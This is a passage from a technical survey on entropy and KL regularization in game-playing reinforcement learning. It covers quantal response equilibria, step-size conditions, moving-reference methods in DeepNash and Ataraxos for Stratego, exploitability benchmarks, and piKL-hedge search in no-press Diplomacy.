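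τ(τ + 2/η) > ‖R‖²/4,

where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, ‖R‖ is 2. At a step size of η = 1, the condition requires a temperature above 0.41. In their simulations at that step size, the policies converged at τ = 0.5 and kept oscillating at τ = 0.3.

In the worked game at τ = 1, the condition allows step sizes up to 1.04. Sokota and colleagues' theorem allows step sizes only up to 1/9, but it holds from any starting point. A sharper condition, which uses the equilibrium policies as well as the payoffs, gives the actual limit near the equilibrium, about 2.2.

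When the temperature τ is low, the largest safe step size is roughly proportional to it. Cutting the entropy coefficient to a tenth therefore requires steps about a tenth as large. PPO's clipping range does not adjust to the entropy coefficient, which may be one reason default settings work badly in these games.

### A benchmark with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues hypothesized that well-tuned methods like PPO do at least as well as neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. To test this, they wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in five games, taking about 30 to 90 seconds per policy. Many earlier papers had measured exact exploitability only in small games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states (situations that a player can distinguish).

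| Game | Information states (millions) | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 | 0.018 |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.000 |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.550 |

In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to play in an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again. Rudolph and colleagues report the average of the two players' exploitabilities.

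The study compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO; PPG, which adds a training phase to PPO; and MMD, implemented here as PPO with a KL penalty toward the previous policy. The other four were NFSP, based on fictitious play; PSRO, which follows double oracle by adding best responses to a growing set of policies; ESCHER, based on CFR; and R-NaD, a regularized method developed for Stratego.

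For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters with three random seeds each, a total of 5,250 runs. They multiplied the default values of most hyperparameters by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. They then ran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because a combination can rank among the best of 50 partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

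PPO, PPG and MMD performed best overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive and PSRO rarely was, although some PSRO runs found an equilibrium in Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

The entropy coefficient had a large effect. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven common libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues kept the coefficient constant throughout training, so even their least exploitable PPO policies were trained with an entropy bonus to the end. Over 10 million steps, the bonus apparently helped learning more than it hurt the results by shifting the equilibrium.

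Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have established their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble each other, and dozens of variants of the losing algorithms exist. The losing algorithms might also do better with settings outside the search or with more training, since preliminary runs suggested that all seven algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods also had an advantage, because their default entropy coefficient came from Sokota and colleagues' work on MMD, which had used two of the same games.

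The benchmark is strong evidence that PPO with enough entropy avoids the failures of naive self-play in games like these. It does not show that the trained policies were close to a QRE, because Rudolph and colleagues measured the policies' exploitability, not their distance from a QRE.

Fan and Farina later got better results from tuned PPO and MMD on three of these games, and still better results by changing how PPO estimates advantages. The standard estimate is noisy because it depends on which later actions the policy happens to sample. This noise fades in single-agent tasks as the policy becomes more certain, but it persists in hidden-information games because good policies there stay random. Fan and Farina's method averages over the possible later actions instead.

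### A direct check against a QRE

Ota and colleagues compared a learned policy with the predicted equilibrium. Their algorithm, KLENT, has one network for the policy and another for the Q-values. It uses both to calculate the MMD update exactly, plays the resulting policy, and trains the policy network to imitate it.

The test was a counting game with seven states and two actions in each, and the player who reaches the final state wins. After 100 games, KLENT had learned the states near the end better than those near the start. After 2,000 games, its policy and Q-values matched the predicted equilibrium. This equilibrium is an agent QRE because the Q-values exclude the entropy bonus.

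Ota and colleagues' convergence proof follows the same order. The payoffs of final moves are fixed, so decisions just before the end converge first and earlier ones follow. The proof covers games of limited length in which both players see everything. It does not apply to games with hidden information, because there the value of a late action depends on what the opponent's earlier moves reveal, and therefore on policies that are still changing.

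KLENT's larger tests, on Go, Hex, Othello and small versions of chess and shogi, also used games without hidden information. KLENT needed a quarter as much simulation as Gumbel AlphaZero, a search-based method, to reach an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents. Without the entropy bonus, its policy in the small shogi game became almost deterministic, and its win rate rose to 75% and then fell. So entropy can help learning even in games that can be played perfectly without randomness.

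### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applied PPO to a much larger game. In Generals.io, two players build armies on a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and try to capture each other's general. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against its current policy, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Over two months on the public ladder, it led all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

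The agent's regularization consisted of clipping and an entropy bonus in the loss. Straka and colleagues point out that a KL penalty toward the previous policy would have turned the method into MMD. They left it out to save computation, and training remained stable. At iteration t the entropy coefficient was

max(0.05(t + 1)^(−0.2), 0.001).

The entropy bonus falls slowly. At iteration 39,000, the last checkpoint in the comparison, the formula gives 0.006, about an eighth of the starting value. The bonus would take more than 300 million iterations to reach its minimum, which is still above zero.

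The deployed policy used a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 iterations, rather than the final parameters. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged network beat the current policy at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Averaging parameters is different from averaging policies, so theorems about average or last-iterate convergence do not directly describe the deployed agent. The agent was very strong against the opponents it played, but its record does not show how much a worst-case opponent could win.

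### When most actions are bad

An entropy bonus favours every action equally, including bad ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players must walk across a grid to the square for their choice. A player who reaches no square in time forfeits, which is worse than losing, and most sequences of steps end in a forfeit.

A strong entropy bonus made the policy forfeit too often. Once the bonus had fallen far enough to stop this, it was too weak to keep the policy mixing, and play settled close to a single choice. With linear annealing, PPO made no progress for about 7 million steps. Maidment and colleagues replaced the uniform reference policy with a moving average of the network's own parameters and kept the penalty's weight constant, and their method converged within 2 million steps. In the ordinary version of the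 game, without the grid, the methods were about equally exploitable by the end.

### Measuring progress while the bonus changes

Annealing τ can lower the sum of expected payoff and entropy bonus even when the policy's expected payoff improves. In Garrido-Merchán's example with three actions, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected payoff from 0.660 to 0.997 but reduces the bonus from 1.020 to 0.004.

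The error is easier to make in zero-sum self-play, because the two players' payoffs add up to zero. If each player's reported value includes its own bonus, any trend in the sum of the two values comes from the bonuses. When the bonus is only in the loss, the critic still predicts plain payoffs, but the total loss in the training log includes the bonus, so changes in the bonus can still affect its trend.

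Another error is to measure exploitability in the game with the entropy bonus. Every QRE then has zero exploitability, however exploitable it is in the real game. The table shows both errors in the worked game, with exploitability summed over the two players.

| Policies | τ used for scoring | Payoff plus bonus | Exploitability with the bonus | Exploitability in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
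| QRE at τ = 10 | 10 | 13.8 | 0 | 0.93 |
| QRE at τ = 1 | 1 | 1.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| QRE at τ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1.27 | 0.11 | 0 |

Measuring exploitability with the entropy bonus included helps check whether learning has converged to the regularized equilibrium, but only exploitability in the original game, without the bonus, measures how well the policy holds up against a best-responding opponent.

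### An entropy coefficient left on

If training converges while the entropy coefficient is still positive, the best one can expect is an agent QRE, at a temperature that depends on both the coefficient and the scale of the advantages. More training at the same temperature will not turn it into a Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* accordingly describes MMD's exploitability as staying above zero. In games such as symmetric matching pennies, however, the QRE is already a Nash equilibrium, because the Nash equilibrium is uniform.

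The remaining errors are mostly small. At τ = 0.05, an action worth 0.05 less than the best one is 37% as likely as the best. With payoffs of 1 and −1, an action that turns a certain win into a certain loss is less likely than the winning action by a factor of exp(40). But small errors can add up over a game. The logit bound limits the loss at each decision to τ log n, so a player who makes T decisions can gain at most Tτ log n by deviating. For five decisions with nine actions each, this bound is 0.55 at τ = 0.05, which is a weak guarantee when payoffs run from −1 to 1.

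Always playing the most likely action does not solve the problem, because it also removes the randomness that equilibrium requires. In the worked game at τ = 1, Row's most likely action is T, and always playing it would raise Row's exploitability from 0.266 to 1.333.

Switching off the entropy bonus at the end of training is risky too, because the bonus stops the players from cycling. A lower entropy coefficient calls for smaller updates. Straka and colleagues reduced the learning rate to about a fifth of its initial value while reducing the entropy coefficient to about an eighth.

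## Removing the penalty to reach Nash play in Stratego

To get from a QRE to a Nash equilibrium, programmers have to remove the entropy bonus without bringing back the cycling it prevents. They can lower the temperature during training, as in Ataraxos, or keep it constant and repeatedly reset the reference policy to the one learning has just converged to, as in DeepNash. Both are strong programs for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights.

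### A reference policy that moves

Perolat and colleagues proposed the moving reference in the same paper in which they proved that unpenalized learning keeps returning to its starting point. Each round has three steps:

1. Penalize the players for departing from a reference policy ρ, which is uniform in the first round.
2. Let the players learn until they reach the KL-regularized equilibrium.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference policy.

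In the worked game with actions H and T, let p₀ and q₀ be the reference probabilities of H for Row and Column. The equilibrium of a round then satisfies

log(p/(1−p)) = log(p₀/(1−p₀)) + (6q − 2)/τ and log(q/(1−q)) = log(q₀/(1−q₀)) + (2 − 6p)/τ.

The table follows the rounds at τ = 1. Both right-hand columns add up the two players' figures.

| Round | Row's probability of H | Column's probability of H | KL divergence of Nash from the policies | Exploitability |
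|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.1133 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.0375 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.267 | 0.0136 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.291 | 0.0051 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.305 | 0.327 | 0.0019 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.320 | 0.345 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.0002 | 0.044 |

Round 1 gives the ordinary QRE. Later rounds spiral in toward the Nash equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/3, although the temperature never changes.

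The bias disappears because the penalty is zero when a policy equals its reference. Suppose a round leaves each player's policy unchanged, so that π = ρ. The equilibrium formula makes π(a) proportional to ρ(a) exp(u(a)/τ), so the expected payoff u(a) must be the same for every action with positive probability. If every action has positive probability, no player can gain by deviating, and the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

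It remains to show that the rounds approach such a point. In a round's equilibrium, u(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a)) is the same for every action a. Let π* be a Nash equilibrium that uses every action. Multiplying by π*(a) − π(a), summing over actions and players, and rearranging the logarithms gives

KL(π* ‖ ρ) − KL(π* ‖ π) = KL(π ‖ ρ) + G/τ,

where each divergence is a sum over players. G is the total that the players would gain if each switched alone to its Nash policy. In a two-player zero-sum game G is never negative, because a Nash policy earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Each round therefore reduces the divergence from Nash by at least KL(π ‖ ρ), the distance the players moved. In the worked game G is zero, and the drop of 0.0758 in the first round equals that distance exactly.

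Perolat and colleagues proved convergence for games in which every Nash equilibrium uses every action, and conjectured that it holds more widely. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, proved a version of this result in which magnetic mirror descent (MMD) solves each round and at least one equilibrium must use every action. Large games rarely meet even this condition, because they contain bad actions that no equilibrium uses.

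The rounds also have to be long enough. If the players reset the reference after every MMD step, it would always equal the current policy, so the penalty would exert no pull. The update would reduce to ordinary mirror descent, which spirals outward in the worked game.

### Moving the reference or lowering the temperature

With a fixed uniform reference, the QRE of the worked game at τ = 0.1 has a total exploitability of 0.046. Six rounds with a moving reference at τ = 1 reach a slightly lower exploitability. They may also take less computation, because MMD's guarantee requires far fewer steps at the higher temperature. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the moving reference, since a program that instead lowers the temperature gradually starts each stage close to the next equilibrium.

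Too high a temperature biases the result when the reference is fixed, but only slows progress when the reference moves. Near the Nash point of the worked game, each round with a moving reference multiplies the remaining distance by 1/√(1 + 16/(9τ²)), which is 0.07 at τ = 0.1, 0.6 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 10.

Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, argue for moving the reference rather than shrinking the penalty, because a shrinking penalty requires a shrinking learning rate, and a suitable schedule is hard to find. They also prove convergence rates for a moving reference with squared distance as the penalty. After T steps, total exploitability is of order log T/√T with exact payoffs and log T/T^(1/10) with noisy ones. At the noisy rate, ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many steps. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues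 (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, improve the rates to about 1/T and 1/T^(1/7) by pulling players toward a weighted average of the latest reference and the first one.

Their paper describes simple shrinking penalties as converging only asymptotically, with no explicit rate, but some methods of this kind do have one. An example is anchored gradient descent ascent, which pulls the players toward a fixed anchor, often their starting point. An earlier proof showed that its squared gradient falls at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/t, without reaching 1/t. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ruiz, Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) strengthens that result. So the theory does not clearly favour either method.

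Experiments in small games suggest that a moving reference is easier to tune than a falling temperature. In Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues lowered the temperature exponentially from 1 to different final values. A final value of 0.05 gave the lowest total exploitability, 0.10, but learning sometimes diverged at lower values. When they instead reset the reference every 75,000 steps, learning converged even at very high temperatures. *NashDreamer*, which trains policies inside a learned model of the game, uses a moving reference partly because this reportedly requires less tuning for each game.

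Yu and colleagues combined a moving reference with PPO. Their method, NashPG, usually reached lower exploitability than MMD, but they kept MMD's temperature fixed at 0.2, so they did not compare NashPG with MMD under a falling temperature. In direct matches, NashPG beat MMD by 0.111 per game in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but its leads in Liar's Dice and Battleship were too small to distinguish from zero. NashPG has no convergence proof, because it uses finite rounds and applies the penalty at each decision point instead of to complete plans.

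### DeepNash

DeepNash applies the moving reference with a neural network. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) call the algorithm Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Stratego was hard because a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Search methods from poker account for every hand an opponent might hold. Doing the same for every Stratego arrangement is impossible, so DeepNash learned to choose moves without search.

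The network learned by self-play how to set up its pieces and how to move them, with a temperature of 0.2 and a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It updated its policy with neural replicator dynamics, a policy-gradient version of the replicator equation. The reference changed every 10,000 learning steps at first and every 100,000 later, for a total of about 160 references over 7.21 million steps. During the first half of each interval, the program gradually replaced the old penalty with the new one to avoid a sudden change in rewards. No round reached an exact equilibrium, so the convergence theorem describes an idealized version of this process.

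The trained policy also needed correcting because its softmax output gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders. A Stratego game can last 2,000 moves, and a player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each of 1,000 turns has a 63% chance of blundering at least once. Opponents who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash made a mistake. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the remaining probabilities, both in a final phase of training and during play. They also added rules to prevent repetitive threats, to track what each side could infer about the other's pieces, and to reject moves that the value network evaluated as clear errors. The theorem does not cover any of these changes to R-NaD's output.

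DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games platform, and reached third place in both the yearly and the all-time rankings.

R-NaD later did worse than PPO in most of the five-game benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues. To test whether the moving reference or the update rule was responsible, Yu and colleagues replaced neural replicator dynamics with PPO and kept the rest of R-NaD. The change sometimes hurt results in Kuhn and Leduc poker but greatly improved them in larger games, so the weakness there seems to lie mainly in the update rule.

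### Ataraxos

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, kept a fixed reference and reduced the weight of the penalty. Their program, Ataraxos, has one network for arranging the pieces and another for moving them. The first receives an entropy bonus. The second pays a KL penalty toward a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. At training iteration t, the weight of this penalty is

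0.05/t^0.3.

Training lasted about 42,000 iterations, so the weight ended near 0.002. At that temperature, if one move is worth 0.01 more than another, its odds against the other are about 150 times what they are under the reference policy.

The size of the updates also fell. The move network's learning rate stayed at its maximum for about 2,300 iterations, then dropped to a twentieth of that by iteration 35,000. This follows the logic of MMD's step-size condition, which allows only small steps at low temperatures. The program remained weak when Sokota and colleagues lowered the penalty too slowly. When they lowered it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost the randomness in its play, stopped learning, and often became easy to exploit.

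The move network trained only on moves with large estimated advantages, at most a quarter of the total. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and improved the final strength. Straka and colleagues report that training on the highest-advantage samples in Generals.io halved the computation per iteration. Because the penalty applies only to the selected moves, its weight is not exactly the temperature of an equilibrium.

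Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples arrangements from this network and plays out the possible moves to a depth of 40 moves, using 1,000 simulations in all. If q̂(a) is the average estimated value of move a, the program chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a)q̂(a) − 0.002 KL(π ‖ ρ) − 0.02 KL(π ‖ π_θ),

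where ρ is the random reference and π_θ is the move network's policy. This is one more MMD step, applied only to the current position. A move whose estimated value is 0.05 higher than another's has its odds multiplied by about ten. The update can be larger than those in training because it cannot disturb the policy elsewhere and its value estimates are more accurate.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
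| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the penalty toward the random reference | 2174 |
| Search without the penalty toward the move network | 1733 |
| Search that assumes the opponent plays at random when guessing pieces | 2148 |

Ataraxos never removes its regularization completely. Removing the penalty toward the move network made search much worse than no search. In the simulations, both sides play like the network, so an almost unpenalized search comes close to a best response to the network, which can fail badly against other opponents. Ataraxos also keeps a small penalty toward the random reference, though the measured gain from it is within the margin of error.

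### Results of Ataraxos

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and received a bonus for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played 40 demonstration games against Ataraxos and won 2.

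Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training, which used more than 30 times as many self-play games, would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at the same prices. The two programs differ in their networks, simulators, update rules and use of search, so this gap does not show that lowering the temperature is better than moving the reference. They have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works.

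Versions of the method for other games show how little of the penalty has to go:

- **Barrage Stratego**, with eight pieces per player. The weight of the move network's penalty stops falling at 0.006, which it reaches after about 560 iterations. Without search, this version won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. With search, it beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 31 wins to 14 with 5 draws.
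- **Hanabi**, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The entropy coefficient falls by only about a fifth during training. Ataraxos set new records with two to five players. With five players, search by everyone raised the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%.
- ***Dou dizhu***, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.199 points per deal.

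The convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum games do not cover Hanabi or *dou dizhu*, where partners hold different information and must coordinate. Success in these games is evidence that the training method works more widely, but not that it finds a Nash equilibrium.

### What wins against people show

Perolat and colleagues say DeepNash converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in Stratego. They support this with results from games it played, because measuring exploitability requires computing a best response, which they call intractable in Stratego.

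Win rates and exploitability can rank policies in opposite orders. If Column tosses a fair coin in the worked game, Row earns 1 per game by always playing H and only 1/3 by playing the Nash policy, yet always playing H has an exploitability of 4/3. A Nash policy guarantees a result against the strongest opponent but does not necessarily win as much as possible from weaker ones.

Results against weak opponents also do not show which strong program is better. Ataraxos won 97 to 99 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs. DeepNash had slightly higher win rates against all five, although it fared much worse against top human players. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues point out that few top players still used Gravon in 2022, and that DeepNash's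 opponents there did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy.

Losses are more informative. Moving first gives no noticeable advantage in Ataraxos's self-play, so the value of Stratego is probably close to zero, and an equilibrium policy would at least break even on average against any opponent. An opponent who comes out ahead over many games therefore shows that a policy is exploitable by at least that margin. Waiting moves exposed a weakness of this kind in DeepNash's uncorrected policy by drawing blunders. Niemeijer found none in Ataraxos and averaged −0.7 per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

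His failure does not limit how much a better opponent could win. Yu and colleagues trained a new PPO agent against each finished policy in their large games. This method searches for weaknesses more systematically than a person can in 20 games, but it still gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The match results show that Ataraxos is stronger than the best human players, but its distance from a Nash equilibrium is unknown.

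## piKL: search tied to human play

DeepNash and Ataraxos use a penalty to stabilize learning, then reduce its effect on the final policy as far as possible. That effect can be useful when a program has to cooperate with people, because a penalty for departing from a policy trained to predict human moves keeps the program close to human conventions. Jacob and colleagues applied this idea to search, the calculation a program does during play to choose a move. They began with chess and Go, where standard search already contains such a penalty, and then designed piKL-hedge (policy-regularized hedge), an algorithm for the board game Diplomacy.

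### Tree search as a KL penalty

Imitation policies for chess and Go predict human moves well but tend to play worse than strong human players. For example, Maia is a family of chess networks, each trained on games between players in one rating band. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays below their level except in the fastest games. Adding search is an obvious remedy.

Programs such as AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. In each position along the line, it tries the action with the highest value of

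Q(a) + cρ(a)√N/(1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found for action a so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, ρ is the policy of a neural network, and c is a constant. The program then plays each action with probability proportional to n(a).

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these probabilities approximate the policy π that maximizes

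Σ π(a)Q(a) − τKL(ρ ‖ π),

where τ is roughly c/√N once N is much larger than the number of actions. A longer search therefore has a weaker penalty. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the KL penalty used so far, which changes the solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) + τρ(a)/π(a) = α, and hence

π(a) = τρ(a)/(α − Q(a)),

where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bad actions lose probability more slowly than under the exponential formula. If ρ gives two moves equal probability and their values differ by 1, then at τ = 0.29 tree search plays the worse move 12% of the time, compared with 3% under the usual penalty. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

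When ρ is an imitation policy, the constant c controls how closely the search follows human play. Jacob and colleagues ran short searches of 50 lines per move and measured how often the program's preferred move matched the human's.

| Players predicted | Imitation alone | Search, c = 5 | Search, c = 2 | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
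| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but well outside the sampling error of about 0.1 points, except for the weakest chess players. Playing strength rose much more, with search at c = 2 winning about 88% of games against its own imitation policy in both chess (with the 1900 model) and Go. Search helped more when the human players had more time. For players rated about 1900, the best setting added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games tested, which is consistent with people planning further ahead when they can.

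In later chess programs, search improved predictions of human moves by varying amounts. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), search raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) combined a newer version of Maia with the chess engine Stockfish. Instead of applying a fixed penalty, it uses a small network that learns how much to adjust the human policy's log-probability for each move, given the engine's evaluations. In blitz games by people rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was slight for players rated 2500 to 2800, but this is weak evidence about whether search would help there, because Carlson supplied engine evaluations for few of their positions.

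### The rules of no-press Diplomacy

Tree search of this kind requires players to move in turn and see the whole position, but in Diplomacy all players move at the same time. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit for each. A player wins by controlling 18 centers.

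On each turn the players write an order for every unit they own and then reveal all the orders together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, support another unit's hold or move, or help carry an army across water. Units of equal strength block each other, so a successful attack usually needs support. Players can support each other's units, but the support counts only if it matches the order the other unit receives. In the full game the players negotiate in private before writing their orders. In the no-press version they can signal their intentions only through their orders.

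An action in this game is a complete set of orders for one player. With about 26 valid orders per unit and up to 17 units, a player often has more than 10²⁰ actions to choose from.

If the surviving players agree to a draw, the usual scoring rule in research divides one point in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers. Players with 15, 10 and 9 centers would score 55%, 25% and 20%. The scores add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum among all seven players, but any two can both gain at the expense of a third. Most experiments put one copy of an agent against six copies of another, so the break-even score is the average of 1/7, or 14.3%.

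### Why self-play and imitation fall short

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the agent DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players, averaging 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA played very well among copies of itself but below average among agents that played more like humans.

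The rule about matching support helps to explain this. When two allies attack a third player, either can move while the other supports, and each arrangement is stable if both expect it. Choosing between them is a coordination game, and nothing in self-play favors the arrangement humans would choose. Even two DORA runs with different random seeds produced incompatible agents. A single copy of one agent scored only 3.2% against six copies of the other, and the reverse matchup gave 7.5%.

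Imitation captures the conventions but plays weakly. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which adds search to an imitation policy. One copy of the imitation policy scored 0.9% against six SearchBots, while one SearchBot scored 52.7% against six copies of the policy. Two leading human players, who took turns playing against six identical programs, averaged 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. In anonymous online games against people, SearchBot scored 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players. However, adding search made the program's choices much less like those of the people it was trained on.

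### A one-turn search

The piKL agent uses the same kind of search as SearchBot:

1. An imitation policy proposes up to 30 of its most likely actions for each of the seven players.
2. A value network trained on human games estimates every player's final score after any combination of these actions.
3. A learning algorithm plays the resulting one-shot game against itself for 512 iterations, controlling all seven players.
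4. The program samples its own action from the policy that the algorithm has found for it, and repeats the process on the next turn.

SearchBot uses regret matching in step 3. This algorithm records how much more each action would have earned than the player's actual policy did, and chooses each action with probability proportional to that amount when it is positive. Human play influences the result through the list of candidates and the value network, but within the list, regret matching gives no preference to the actions people usually choose.

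### The piKL-hedge algorithm

Jacob and colleagues changed step 3 by giving each player a KL penalty, with weight τ, toward the imitation policy ρ. Hedge, the algorithm they adapted, is the exponential rule from the section on Q-learning. On each iteration of piKL-hedge, every player samples an action from its current policy. Each player then works out what all of its candidate actions would have earned against the others' sampled actions, and updates its averages. If ū(a) is the average for action a after t iterations, the new policy satisfies

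log π(a) = w[log ρ(a) + ū(a)/τ] + constant, with w = ητt/(1 + ητt),

where η is a learning rate. The weight w starts near 0, which makes early policies close to uniform, and rises toward 1. The policy therefore approaches the KL-regularized response to the others' average play, much as in smooth fictitious play. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, uses a simplified form of the same update.

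Sampling the other players' actions keeps the computation manageable. If seven players have 30 actions each, there are about 22 billion possible combinations, but an iteration needs only 210 evaluations. At the end, the program plays the average of its policies from all iterations.

The payoffs are scores between 0 and 1, so the temperature τ can be compared directly with differences in score. Suppose people choose a familiar action nine times as often as an unusual one, and the value network rates the unusual one higher by 0.005, or half a percentage point of final score. At τ = 0.1, the KL-regularized response takes the unusual action 10.5% of the time, compared with 10% for people. At τ = 0.001, the figure is 94%. At this lower temperature, the response follows human habit only when the estimated scores are within a few thousandths of each other.

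Earlier programs, including AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, used KL penalties toward human play during training. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), these penalties were usually meant to help exploration or reduce the amount of data needed, whereas piKL uses the penalty to predict people and coordinate with them.

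### What the theorems guarantee

A player's regret R is the total payoff that the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned, minus what the player earned. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL-hedge's regret over T iterations, measured in penalized payoffs, grows only in proportion to log T, whatever the other players do. The regret per iteration, R/T, therefore goes to zero.

It follows that in any finite game, with any number of players, the average policy π̄ stays near the reference policy:

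KL(π̄ ‖ ρ) ≤ (D + R/T)/τ,

where D is the range of the payoffs. The proof compares the player with one who always plays ρ and so never pays a penalty. Leaving ρ can raise the payoff by at most D per iteration. If the average penalty were larger than D, the player would regret not having played ρ.

This upper limit is loose in Diplomacy. With D = 1, it is 10 at τ = 0.1 and 1,000 at τ = 0.001, but no policy can have a divergence above 10 from the reference if every candidate action has a reference probability of at least 0.00005. The same proof gives a more useful limit if one replaces D with the payoff the player actually gains over always playing ρ. Once the regret per iteration is negligible, a gain of 0.02 at τ = 0.1 limits the divergence to 0.2.

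Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach a KL-regularized equilibrium, which is a QRE if the reference policy is uniform. By the bounds in the first section, this equilibrium is also an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Diplomacy has seven players, so this second result does not apply. The piKL paper's introduction describes convergence to an equilibrium without mentioning the restriction, but the proof depends on it. The agent also departs from the theory in ways that would matter even in a two-player game. It stops after 512 iterations, and its learning rate falls over time, whereas the regret proof uses a constant rate. More importantly, solving each turn exactly would not solve the whole game, because the search considers only a few of the possible actions and its value estimates come from human games, not from the agent's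 own future policy.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

With more than two players, no-regret learning has a weaker guarantee. If all players have vanishing regret, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines these using a mediator who draws one action for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if every player does at least as well by following the mediator as by committing beforehand to any one fixed action.

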